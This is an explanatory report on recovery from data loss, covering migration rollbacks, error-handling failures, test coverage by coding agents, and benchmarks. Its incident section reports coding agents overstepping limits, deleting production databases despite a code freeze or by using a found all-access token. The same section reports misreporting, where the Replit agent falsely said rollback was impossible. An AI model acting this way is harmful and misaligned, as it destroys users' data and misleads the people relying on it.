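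The test for an expand-and-contract change is whether the old application still works after the new one has been writing data. If the new version saves a changed surname only in `last_name`, the previous surname will reappear when developers go back to the old version. Keeping two versions of a schema in step takes a lot of code. For a small example application, *Living in Parallel Realities* (2016) counted 359 lines of handwritten SQL to add a second schema version and 182 to migrate the data to it, compared with three lines and one line in the paper's own specialised language. Once developers drop the old column, they can't recover its original contents without a backup.

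Newer tools solve some of these problems. Atlas works out a rollback from the current state of the database instead of using a script written before the change. On MySQL it reverses one statement at a time and records its progress, so an engineer can run it again after a failure. By default it also checks that the rollback won't delete data. On the table of names, this check would stop the rollback rather than delete the first and last names. But Atlas doesn't refill a column that an earlier migration emptied. In Atlas's own example, the plan adds back a dropped column, `account_name`, but has no step for recovering its values. Prisma now treats a rollback as a newly planned migration and has a command to confirm that the database matches the earlier schema. Even with these features, engineers still need to compare the data.

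### Coding agents and migrations

Coding agents run migration tools, and at least one maker of these tools has tried to limit the damage they can do. In August 2025, Prisma (2025) released a safeguard that detects when Claude Code, Cursor or one of several other agents is running its software. If the agent tries to force a reset, which drops and recreates the database, the command fails and the agent gets an error message with instructions to stop, explain the danger to the user and continue only with the user's explicit consent. This may prevent data loss, but it doesn't test whether the agent can reverse a migration.

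*AptMQL-Bench* (2026) had agents write scripts for a forward migration from SQLite, which stores data in tables, to MongoDB, which stores it in documents. It warns that an agent may overlook some columns of a wide table, or leave out a whole table because it judges the data obsolete. To catch this, a program looks for each source value in its most likely new location and flags any that are missing. A human reviewer then separates real losses from intended changes, such as a new date format, and works with the agent until every table is accounted for. Liquibase's and GitLab's rollback tests lack this kind of data comparison, but the *AptMQL-Bench* procedure doesn't include migrating the data back.

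No published study appears to have measured how often coding agents include down scripts with their migrations, or whether those scripts work. In related experiments, Sah and colleagues' benchmark of recovery has database tasks, and *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) examines schema changes among other mistakes. A direct study could use *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which collected 932,791 code changes proposed by five coding agents in 116,211 software projects. Researchers could pick out the changes that contain migrations and run their down scripts on tables with realistic rows.

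## Why error-handling code goes untested: the study of 198 software failures

Engineers start a restore or a migration rollback on purpose, but most recovery paths are error handlers, much smaller pieces of code that a program runs automatically when one of its operations fails. In Java, an operation signals failure by throwing an exception, and a "catch block" contains the code that responds to it. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, traced how large data systems had failed and found faulty error handlers behind most of the worst outages.

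### How the researchers chose the failures

The researchers studied five programs that store or process data across many machines: the databases Cassandra and HBase, the file system HDFS, the data-processing framework MapReduce and the in-memory store Redis. Their bug trackers held 17,216 reported failures. The researchers kept only serious failures from 2010 or later and dropped any reported by the developer assigned to fix them, since those had probably come up in internal testing. They then randomly selected about 40 of the remaining failures for each program, 198 in all.

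Two researchers separately examined each failure's ticket, logs, code and fix, then agreed on a diagnosis. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures and published its diagnoses as *An Analysis of Production Failures in Distributed Data-intensive Systems*.

The researchers classed 48 of the 198 failures as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data. HBase accounts for 21 of the 48 and Cassandra for two.

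### The 48 catastrophic failures

In 44 of these 48 failures (92%), the program detected an error that need not have been serious, then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25% of the other 150 failures, so wrong error handling played a part in roughly 41% of the whole sample.

Retellings sometimes confuse these numbers. In a 2017 letter to KV, the pen name of *ACM Queue* columnist George Neville-Neil, a reader gives the number of failures due to wrong error handling as "48 in total, or 92 percent", but 48 is the number of all catastrophic failures. The paper breaks these down by percentage, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages.

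| What went wrong | Share of the 48 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | 12 |
| The handler shut the system down over too broad a class of errors | 8% | 4 |
| The handler was unfinished, with a comment such as "TODO" | 2% | 1 |
| The handler had another fault that any test running it would have exposed | 23% | 11 |
| The handler had a complex fault | 34% | 16 |
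| The cause was not wrong error handling | 8% | 4 |

The first three rows, 35% in all, are what Yuan and colleagues call trivial mistakes. One such mistake turned a partial failure in HBase into data loss. When part of a table grows too large, HBase splits it in two. In this case, HBase removed the record of the old part, but then the file system returned an error, so it never created the new parts. The handler only wrote "split failed" to the log. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler retry the split.

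In HDFS, developers wrote a handler to shut down a storage machine if its software version was wrong. But the handler caught every kind of error, so a glitch in the central server brought down the whole cluster. The unfinished handler was in MapReduce. Jobs hung after a rare restart, and a user reported having to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill leftover processes.

Simple checks could have prevented 28 failures, or 58%, counting the 11 that any test of the handler would have exposed. The complex faults were harder to foresee. In one, a computer with faulty memory reported that almost every block of data it read from HDFS was corrupt. HDFS accepted the reports without checking its own copies and marked good data as unrecoverable for everyone. A test with a single corrupt block would not have exposed this fault.

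### The Aspirator checker

The researchers then built Aspirator, a program that searches compiled Java code for the three trivial mistakes without running it. They estimate that it would have prevented 33% of the 40 catastrophic failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS and MapReduce. The other eight of the study's 48 catastrophic failures were in Redis, which Aspirator can't check because it is written in C.

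The researchers ran Aspirator on the current versions of nine systems, which contained 36,745 handlers. It found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices whose consequences the researchers couldn't determine, and raised 115 false alarms. They reported 171 of the problems to developers, who fixed 73, confirmed another 70 and rejected 17. The paper's headline figure of 143 combines the fixed and confirmed problems, so it is out of the 171 reported, not the 500 found. Most of the nine systems already used a checker with more than 400 rules. Aspirator also found five empty handlers in its own code.

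Aspirator can detect a missing or unfinished handler, but it can't check whether a complete one works. For example, Aspirator would not flag a handler that charged the customer's card again after every timeout.

### What a sample of failures can support

The study starts from failures, so it doesn't show how often error handlers fail. Errors that are handled correctly rarely lead to bug reports, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see such cases. The 92% would be the same whether the handlers in these systems went wrong once in a hundred runs or once in a billion. The 121 bugs in 36,745 handlers don't give a failure rate either, because that count covers only three kinds of mistake and doesn't reflect how often each handler runs.

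The 92% figure is also high partly because engineers design such systems to survive the loss of a machine, so an outage of the whole cluster usually requires both an initial fault and a failed recovery. The share may be lower in other systems. The paper cites a study of an IBM operating system in the late 1980s that attributed 36% of high-impact failures to incorrect error recovery.

One might also object that the category "wrong error handling" is too broad, since a handler can call almost any other code in the system. The researchers reply that many of the bugs were visible in the catch block itself. Their answer is convincing for the trivial mistakes but less so for the 16 complex ones.

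The study gives good evidence that recovery code was usually at fault when these five systems failed badly, and that developers could have caught more than half of those failures with a simple check. The programs were mature and widely used, and the developers of Hadoop, which includes HDFS and MapReduce, even had their own tool for injecting faults.

### Why developers leave these tests out

One explanation is that people who test a hypothesis tend to pick cases that would confirm it, a habit known as positive test strategy. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with varying expertise did this when testing software. According to *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, a review of such research, testers run about four times as many tests meant to show that a program works as tests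 meant to challenge it. An abstract from PPIG (2010), a workshop on the psychology of programming, attributes the same preference to confirmation bias.

This can only be part of the explanation. A test to confirm that a program survives a dropped connection would also be a positive test. The bias leads people to neglect recovery only if they see the program's job as what it does when nothing fails, as Neville-Neil believes most do. In his experience, managers and colleagues regard only the part that does the job as "the code", and programmers find error handling less interesting to write.

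Yuan and colleagues suggest several reasons, based on developers' replies and comments in the code. Some developers don't consider an error important until it causes an outage, or put new features first when a deadline is close. Others don't understand when the error could occur. In CloudStack, a handler's comment on why the error might happen reads "Ask God not me". Others think the error can't happen. One empty handler in HBase contained the comment "Will never happen", but a number too large for its data type could have triggered the error, and ignoring it could have lost data. These examples don't show how common such attitudes are.

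Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, measured how often ordinary test suites trigger exceptions. They ran the test suites of 25 Python systems and recorded every exception, including those the program handled internally. Of the 5,372 methods (named blocks of code) the tests executed, 21.4% raised an exception at least once. In the median method of this group, one call in ten raised an exception. For example, Python's calendar library has a method that rejects months outside the range 1 to 12. Its tests call the method 221 times, three times with an invalid month.

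These figures do not prove neglect. Three calls may be plenty for such a simple rule, and many of the methods that raised no exception may have had none to raise. Exceptions can also be routine. One method in the web framework Flask raised an exception in 441 of its 448 calls because that is how it signals the "no" result of a simple check. The share of error handlers that no test runs would be a better measure, but Hora and Fraser counted only exceptions that occurred. They do cite many earlier studies in which developers tested normal behaviour more than exceptions.

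Error states are also rare and can be hard to set up. In the sample of 198 failures, 77% required more than one event, such as a write followed by the start of a new machine, and the order usually mattered. Reproducing the failures took little equipment. Three machines were enough for 98% of them, and the researchers judged that a unit test, a small automated test of one piece of code, could reproduce 77%. It is harder to think of the right sequence before it happens. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from each handler and working backwards to a test that triggers it, because faults injected from outside may never reach the handler.

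### Tests written by coding agents

Coding agents now write many tests, and they don't get bored or run out of time as people do. Several studies from 2026 examine whether their tests also leave error-handling code untested.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The study started with 4,882 code changes by five agents from the *AIDev* collection and, for the merged changes that could be built, checked which new lines any test executed. In Python, tests missed 81.0% of the 1,356 lines that dealt with catching exceptions. In Java, they missed 86.0%, but of only 43 lines. Python tests also missed most other code, including 63.1% of assignments and 73.6% of method calls, so the gap specific to error handling is modest there. The gap is much larger in Java, where tests missed only 16.1% of assignments. The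 study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents do worse than people.

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 test-writing tasks and concluded that the agents "write tests that mainly test happy paths". The researchers checked the tests by running them against a version of the code that did nothing. In one task, GPT-5.4 tested an email-processing function with messages it had already seen, and checked that it processed none. The empty version also processed none, so the test passed. The researchers also report that agents rarely test what a function should not do or what should stay unchanged. Tests of recovery need such checks, for example that a retry did not create a second charge.

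Other comparisons favour the agents. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) deleted the human tests from 240 projects and asked three agents to write new ones. On average, the agents' tests executed more of the code, caught more deliberately introduced bugs and covered more edge cases than the human tests, although their lead was smaller on larger projects. One agent kept tests with a faulty oracle (the check that decides whether a test passes) in 11.1% of the 675 runs analysed separately. Some of these tests preserved behaviour that the agent had recognised as wrong.

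In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) scored agents' Python tests at 0.62 for the variety of their boundary inputs, and human tests at 0.32. They counted values such as zero, an empty list or a missing value in the test's text, but a test can include all of these without simulating a lost connection or a crash halfway through a job.

In everyday work the difference between agents and people may be small. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged changes to Java projects and, within each project, compared changes that involved an agent with those that didn't. Changes that involved an agent were more likely to alter test code. In the 95 projects they could build, the researchers detected no difference in how well tests covered the changed program code, but they didn't report error handlers separately.

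Agents also seem to rely more on mocks, which are stand-ins for other software, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026). A mock makes it easy to simulate a failed payment service, but if it always returns a successful response, the test doesn't cover that failure.

Together, these studies suggest that agents handle unusual inputs well but, like people, often leave error handlers untested. They don't support a general claim that agents write worse tests than people, and none of them compares how much of the error-handling code each group tests.

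### Database benchmarks that scored recovery

Recovery can be measured with a standard test. Vieira and Madeira published one for databases in 2003, in *A Dependability Benchmark for OLTP Application Environments*. They observed that administrators concentrate on speed and seldom learn how good their recovery settings are, because faults are rare, so their benchmark, DBench-OLTP, causes faults deliberately.

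It builds on TPC-C, a standard speed test that simulates the orders, payments and deliveries of a wholesale supplier. The first phase measures speed without faults. The second injects one fault at a time, in these steps:

1. Restore the database to a known state and run the workload until its speed is steady.
2. Inject an administrator's mistake, such as deleting a table.
3. Wait for a set time that represents how long an administrator would take to notice.
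4. Run the recovery procedure and time it.
5. Continue the workload, then check the data against business rules and the database's own description of its structure.

The benchmark reports speed and cost under faults, the number of data errors, and availability (the share of time the system could serve its users). The last step checks whether the system behaved correctly.

Vieira and Madeira tested ten combinations of database version, settings, operating system and hardware, each with 97 faults. Fifty-seven of the 97 faults deleted files from disk, as a GitLab engineer did in 2017. Checks found no data errors in any system. Availability for users ranged from 68.7% to 83.9%.

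The system with the highest availability recovered best but ranked only eighth for speed, so a buyer who looked only at the speed test would have missed it. The fastest system ranked fourth for availability. The two slowest systems also had the worst availability, so greater speed did not always mean lower availability.

The benchmark injected only administrators' mistakes, because the researchers knew of no practical way to simulate software bugs. Since it used a fixed time for noticing each fault and ran automatically, it didn't test whether a person would spot the problem or choose the right repair. Still, building the benchmark and testing all ten systems took one experienced person only 50 working days.

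Researchers kept working on dependability benchmarks, but the benchmarks did not become standard practice. A follow-up paper, *How to Specify Dependability Benchmarks for OLTP Application Environments*, criticized researchers for neglecting to validate them. In a talk to a conference of the TPC, the industry body behind TPC-C, Vieira (2009) still called dependability benchmarking a recent research field, while performance benchmarking was well established. A year later, Vieira (2010) proposed adding mistakes such as a dropped table or a deleted file to the TPC's existing tests, but there is no sign that the TPC did so. *Under Pressure Benchmark for DDBMS Availability* (2013) proposed a benchmark for databases spread over several machines, which earlier availability benchmarks had not covered.

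Vieira and Madeira wrote in 2003 that a benchmark becomes a standard only when the industry and its customers agree to use it. They couldn't name the databases they tested, partly because commercial licences generally prohibited publishing performance results.

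## Three deletions of production data by coding agents: Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS

In 2025 and 2026, coding agents accidentally deleted data from the live systems of three organisations. Vieira and Madeira had made the same kind of deletion deliberately, removing tables and files to test how well a database would recover. All three organisations got their data back, but in each case somebody was wrong about whether that was possible.

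### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses, on Replit, a platform that hosts apps and supplies an AI agent to write them. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the production database after nine days of work. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. At the time, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live data, so the agent could reach the real records.

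Replit already had a rollback feature. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start documentation described rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, which would also reverse changes to the database. But the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He seems to have believed it, and Analytics India Magazine reported as fact that the deletion could not be reversed.

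Lemkin then recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reported. SaaStr treats the recovery as proof that the agent was wrong about the rollback. Neither account lists the steps he took or compares the recovered records with the originals.

SaaStr also says the agent "lied", but offers a simpler explanation. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, so it had little basis for any answer, though it could have told Lemkin that it didn't know.

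### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering. His account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, gives the fullest timeline for any of the three incidents.

On the evening of 26 February, he was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud. He managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. The agent had advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

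The deletion happened in these steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create all of it again.
2. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer. The agent unpacked them, which put the state file for the production system in place.
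4. The agent announced that it would use the command `terraform destroy`, since this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it run.

The command deleted everything listed in the state file, including the database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Fortune (2026) attributes the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev places more blame on his decision to let an agent run such commands.

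He expected to restore a snapshot, because AWS made one every night at 2 AM. The AWS console still listed that morning's backup as an event, but he couldn't open the snapshot. He had never tested the restore from start to finish. When he asked the agent where the database was, it correctly answered that the database was gone.

AWS support confirmed that the request had deleted the snapshots along with the database. But they also found a snapshot on their side that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had paid for a higher level of support to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his bill.

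Grigorev rebuilt the database from this snapshot, counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of answers and saw that the homework was there. He doesn't give an earlier count for comparison. If the snapshot was taken at 2 AM, it would have been missing about 21 hours of submissions, but he doesn't mention any loss.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. An agent deleted the company's production database on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

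Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. In an unrelated file, it found an API token, a secret string that authorises requests to another program. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. With one request, the agent deleted the volume, or virtual disk, that held the production database. Railway's API didn't require confirmation.

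PocketOS had relied on Railway's volume backups, which were stored on the volume itself. Railway warned in a line of its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy that Crane could still use was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Stripe was still billing some new customers who were missing from the restored database. GitLab's users had the same kind of mismatch between systems in 2017.

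Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Early reports treated the loss as final. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss". Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that months of essential data were gone.

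Railway then recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* described the restoration as "apparently in full". *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed it. None of these accounts explains how PocketOS combined the recovered data with the bookings its customers had rebuilt.

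Which copy Railway used is less certain. Abdelwahab writes in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up backups, but he doesn't say outright that PocketOS's data came from one. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* says it did, and that the restore took about an hour. If the restore was that short, PocketOS spent most of the outage waiting to hear that a recovery was possible.

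Crane had good reason to expect that the data was gone for good, because Railway had been telling customers that such deletions were final. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that a delete request would permanently remove the volume and its data. In March or soon after, a customer, grygoriiperkhun9075, asked for help with lost files (*Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*), and a Railway employee replied that the company didn't maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. On 13 April another customer, antjanlaban, deleted the wrong production volume with the same type of request that Cursor's agent later sent (*Postgress volume lost*). An employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and offered no recovery.

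Perhaps the disaster backups didn't cover those two customers, or the support staff didn't know about the backups. In January 2017, GitLab had documentation for backups that didn't exist. Railway seems instead to have had a recovery path that its customers could not have learned about from its documentation.

### The agents' explanations of themselves

Much of the coverage of PocketOS quoted the agent's "confession". When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken its rules. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's explanation of its own behavior and so isn't wholly reliable.

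The objection applies more to the motive than to the deletion. Railway confirms that the agent found the token on Crane's machine, that the token had access to the whole account, and that the API carried out the request at once. Only the agent's reply supports the claim that it mistook the volume for one limited to staging. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation from the text it has, and a question asked just after a disaster invites an admission of guilt.

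The same goes for the Replit agent's statement, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it "panicked instead of thinking". Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of what it had done, and it answered 95 out of 100. SaaStr's account partly attributes the deletion to the panic, although no evidence of panic has come out other than the agent's statement.

Grigorev's explanation is stronger. His agent gave its reason for using `terraform destroy` before it ran the command, so there is at least a record of what he let it do. The way Terraform works also explains the damage, because the command deletes the production system if the state file lists it, whatever the agent's reasons for running it.

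### Backups that the same command can delete

| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about recovery before the deletion | No account mentions one | Nightly snapshots would be available | Volume backups would be available |
| First answer about recovery afterwards | The agent ruled out a rollback | Support confirmed the loss of the snapshots, but found another copy | The provider couldn't say for more than 30 hours |
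| What brought the data back | A recovery by the user, apparently with the platform's rollback | A copy that only AWS could reach | A copy held by Railway, probably a disaster backup |

Grigorev and Crane were too confident about recovery before the deletions, while the Replit agent and the early reports about PocketOS were too pessimistic about it afterwards. These three cases are enough to show that both mistakes happen, and that an agent's claim about whether data can be recovered is a poor reason to give up on a recovery or to count on one.

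Like Yuan and colleagues' sample of failures, these cases can't show how often either mistake happens. They also can't show that deleted data is usually recovered, even though it was in all three. Similar deletions can get very different amounts of attention. Leib reports that Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, whereas the customer who made the same deletion on 13 April got a single reply on a support forum. Estimating a rate would require controlled runs, such as the experiment on database restores that these incidents prompted.

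Grigorev and Crane each had backups, but in both cases the command that deleted the database also deleted the backups. A backup is independent of the original only if it survives whatever destroys the original, so its independence depends on the failure. Railway's volume backups would have helped if the agent had dropped a table and left the volume alone, so Crane went too far in writing that they protect against no failure that actually matters.

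Railway's disaster backups have the opposite gap. In May, a customer, docrocket-mad, asked Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received, in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. An SQL command had erased the contents of the customer's production database but left the volume intact. Someone whose role the thread doesn't show replied that the safeguard covered the deletion of volumes, not commands inside a database. The customer accepted this but complained that Railway's post about PocketOS had arguably implied wider protection.

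Storing a backup in a separate place doesn't protect it from an agent that has access to that place too. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends regular exports as an offsite copy that would survive anything that happens to the project. But its instructions put the storage bucket for these exports inside the same project, where a token with access to the whole account might be able to delete both the database and the exports. The guide also allows storage outside Railway, which would avoid this risk as long as the agent can't find the password to that storage.

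### What changed afterwards

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within 72 hours. The platform would create separate databases for development and production and restrict the agent to the development database by default. Users would also get a planning mode in which the agent couldn't edit their code, and the agent would get access to Replit's documentation. Most of these changes make another deletion less likely, and access to the documentation could also improve the agent's advice after one.

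Replit now offers different recovery methods for development and production databases. A checkpoint rollback restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the production database. An agent would therefore be right today to say that a checkpoint rollback can't recover lost production data.

For production databases, Replit turns on point-in-time recovery, which can return the data to any second of the past seven days. The owner can shorten this window to six hours or switch the feature off. A restore replaces the live data and only works backwards, so an owner who picks too early a time can't return to a later one. Replit lets the owner look through the old data before restoring it, at least for most databases. Restoring production data doesn't change the code, so the owner has to roll back the code separately if the two no longer match.

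Paying customers can add daily backups. Replit skips these backups while a database is archived, which happens after 24 hours without access. When an owner restores a daily backup, only Replit's support staff can recover the data it replaced.

On 1 May 2026, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that volumes deleted through the API, the method Cursor's agent had used, now stay recoverable for 48 hours, like volumes deleted in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays the deletion of a volume's backups and will review how it presents the access levels of its tokens. Forty-eight hours would have been enough for Crane, who alerted Railway within ten minutes, but not for an owner who discovers on Monday afternoon that an agent deleted a volume on Friday.

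Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the guide to restoring PostgreSQL says that only offsite exports survive the deletion of a volume. Neither mentions the disaster backups. Customers may still be wise to plan without them, since Railway decides when to use them.

Grigorev describes changes to his own setup but none by AWS. He no longer lets his agents run Terraform commands, and he keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He also turned on deletion protection, though he admits someone could still disable it from the command line. Every night an automated job now builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query on it, such as counting the rows in one table. He has published the design of this restore test but no results.

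Replit's documentation and Railway's announcements don't report any test of the new recovery paths either. Abdelwahab writes that Railway continuously tests its own AI agent on real-world cases, but those tests concern the agent's behaviour. The PostgreSQL guide warns customers that "a backup you have never restored is unverified". It describes a drill in which they restore an export to a scratch database, compare row counts with production, check some recent rows, and record how long the restore took and how old the data was. The drill would test the export well, but it doesn't cover undoing a volume deletion.

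In August, a Railway customer, alfer-svg, complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* that a volume was still there after several apparently successful attempts to delete it. Railway's support bot replied that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period, which no one could shorten. The delay was evidently working, but nobody in the thread tried to restore the volume.

*Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* describes an ordinary restore that failed in June. The customer, mycal2, was trying to recover a dental website's database from Railway's backups, but each attempt created a new volume that never connected to the database and disappeared after about 20 minutes. Railway's staff blamed a bug in the platform and assured the customer on 20 June that the backups were fully intact. Five days later they said that the data had vanished before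 the oldest backup was made, so every backup held an empty database. They rebuilt the records of nine dental practices from deleted data still on the disk, but without some large fields such as photo galleries.

A restore drill that checked the contents would have exposed both problems before the customer needed the data. Grigorev's nightly query will catch an empty backup only if his job treats a count of zero as a failure.

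## What agent benchmarks score and what they cannot see

Few buyers will run a restore drill on every agent they consider, but they can look up each agent's scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic checks. Many benchmarks use final-state scoring, which grades an agent only by the state or answer at the end of a task. Such a score could still reflect how well an agent recovers, because an agent that can't cope with failures will finish fewer tasks. How much the score reflects recovery depends on what goes wrong during the runs and what the benchmark checks afterwards.

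### What the checks cover

Four well-known benchmarks differ widely in what they check. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop, changing bookings and issuing refunds for a simulated customer. In SWE-bench, the agent gets a software project and a real bug report from GitHub, and has to write a fix. Terminal-Bench has tasks on a computer's command line. GAIA has questions that require web searches, calculations or reading attached files.

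| Benchmark | What a program checks at the end | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Whether the database matches a target state | How it got there, and any effect outside the database |
| SWE-bench | Whether the agent's patch passes the project's tests | Changes outside the patch, and faults that no test covers |
| Terminal-Bench | Whether the agent's working environment passes tests written for the task | Anything those tests don't examine |
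| GAIA | Whether a short answer matches the correct one | Everything the agent did to find it |

In τ-bench, an agent succeeds only if its changes bring the database to the expected final state, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). If the agent books a flight twice or cancels the wrong passenger's trip, the database will differ from the target and the run fails. SWE-bench reruns tests that passed before the fix, which can expose code that the agent broke.

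τ-bench gives the same score to an agent that made no mistakes and to one that cancelled the wrong booking and then restored it perfectly. It could even fail an agent that recovered well. Suppose an agent charges a customer twice and refunds the second charge. If the database lists every payment, it now has two entries that the target lacks, although the customer has paid the right amount. Compensating actions like this refund often leave such traces. *Always-On Agents* points out that τ-bench and AppWorld, another benchmark in which agents change stored data, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace a wrong action and undo it.

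The target can also be wrong. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

Agents meet some errors on these benchmarks, such as a typo in a command, a booking tool that rejects a badly formatted date, or a first patch that fails a test. An agent that can't respond to such errors scores badly, so the score partly measures skill at recovering. But these errors usually stop a request before it changes anything, so the agent can correct the request and try again. They rarely leave the agent unsure whether a payment went through.

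### Why recovery drops out

Part of the reason is that coding agents usually begin a benchmark task with a clean copy of a project and a bug report, as Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, points out in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). In real use, they find files and edits left over from earlier attempts. After a benchmark run, the testers can throw the environment away, so nobody has to repair what the agent broke. This setup makes results repeatable and gives every agent the same start, but it also means that damage doesn't lower the agent's score unless the final check happens to cover it.

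Benchmark designers also have good reason to keep the tools working when they compare models, since an outage on the day of a test could lower one model's score. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares six earlier benchmarks, including SWE-bench and τ-bench, and credits none of them with full fault injection. The only one to get partial credit, StableToolBench, does almost the opposite of fault injection: it stores the responses of online tools so that they stay the same between runs. Rabanser and colleagues' test software also retries brief API failures up to three times.

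Agents are also easy to rank by success rate. Recovery is harder to reduce to one number, because an agent may finish the task but leave a double charge, or abandon the task and leave everything in order. The same problem arose in Vieira and Madeira's database benchmark, where the rankings for speed and availability differed.

### Twelve metrics of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, also think that a single success rate says too little about an agent. They propose twelve metrics in four groups:

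- Consistency has four metrics, which compare repeated runs of the same task by outcome, by the types of action the agent took, by the order of those actions, and by cost.
- Robustness has three, which compare normal accuracy with accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change, and when users word their requests differently.
- Predictability has three, which compare the agent's stated confidence with its actual results.
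- Safety has two, for which a language model acts as judge. They measure how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm the violations could do.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each of 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 checked τ-bench tasks five times. Accuracy rose steadily over this period, but overall reliability improved only a little.

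The metric closest to recovery is fault robustness:

fault robustness = min(accuracy under faults / baseline accuracy, 1)

If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally and 76% when tools fail, it scores 76/80, or 0.95. The score can't exceed 1, even if the agent does better when tools fail.

Accuracy here means the share of tasks completed, so every failed task counts the same in the ratio. On τ-bench, an agent that gives up after a timeout and leaves the customer's account untouched gets the same score as one that tries again and charges the customer twice, although only the second leaves a charge to reverse.

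Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and still high on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models "handle genuine technical failures gracefully", though they add that their tests cover only some of the disruptions that agents meet in practice. The way they injected the faults gives a further reason for caution. In their published pseudocode, each call has a 20% chance of a fault. The fault injector then makes up to three attempts to recover, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent receives an error only if all three attempts fail, and the probability of that is

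0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2% of calls. The paper's text describes these attempts as the agent's own, but in the pseudocode the injector makes them and the agent never learns of them. If a task takes ten calls, the agent has about a 19% chance of receiving any error at all. An agent that failed every time it received one would still score about 0.81, so high scores are weak evidence that the models recover well.

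The injected errors are also easy to recover from. The pseudocode returns a timeout without running the tool, so the agent can safely repeat the request. None of the errors is a lost acknowledgment, where a charge goes through but the confirmation is missing. The paper lists "partial failure" among its seven types of fault, but uses the term for incomplete or truncated data in a response, not for an action that took effect halfway.

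None of the twelve metrics measures whether an agent undid the damage it caused. The closest is harm severity, for which the judge, GPT-4o, rates each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions place recoverable issues near the bottom of the scale and require it to note whether the agent recovered, so a repaired mistake might get a lower rating. But the judge is given only a record of the run, and nothing in the procedure checks that the repair worked.

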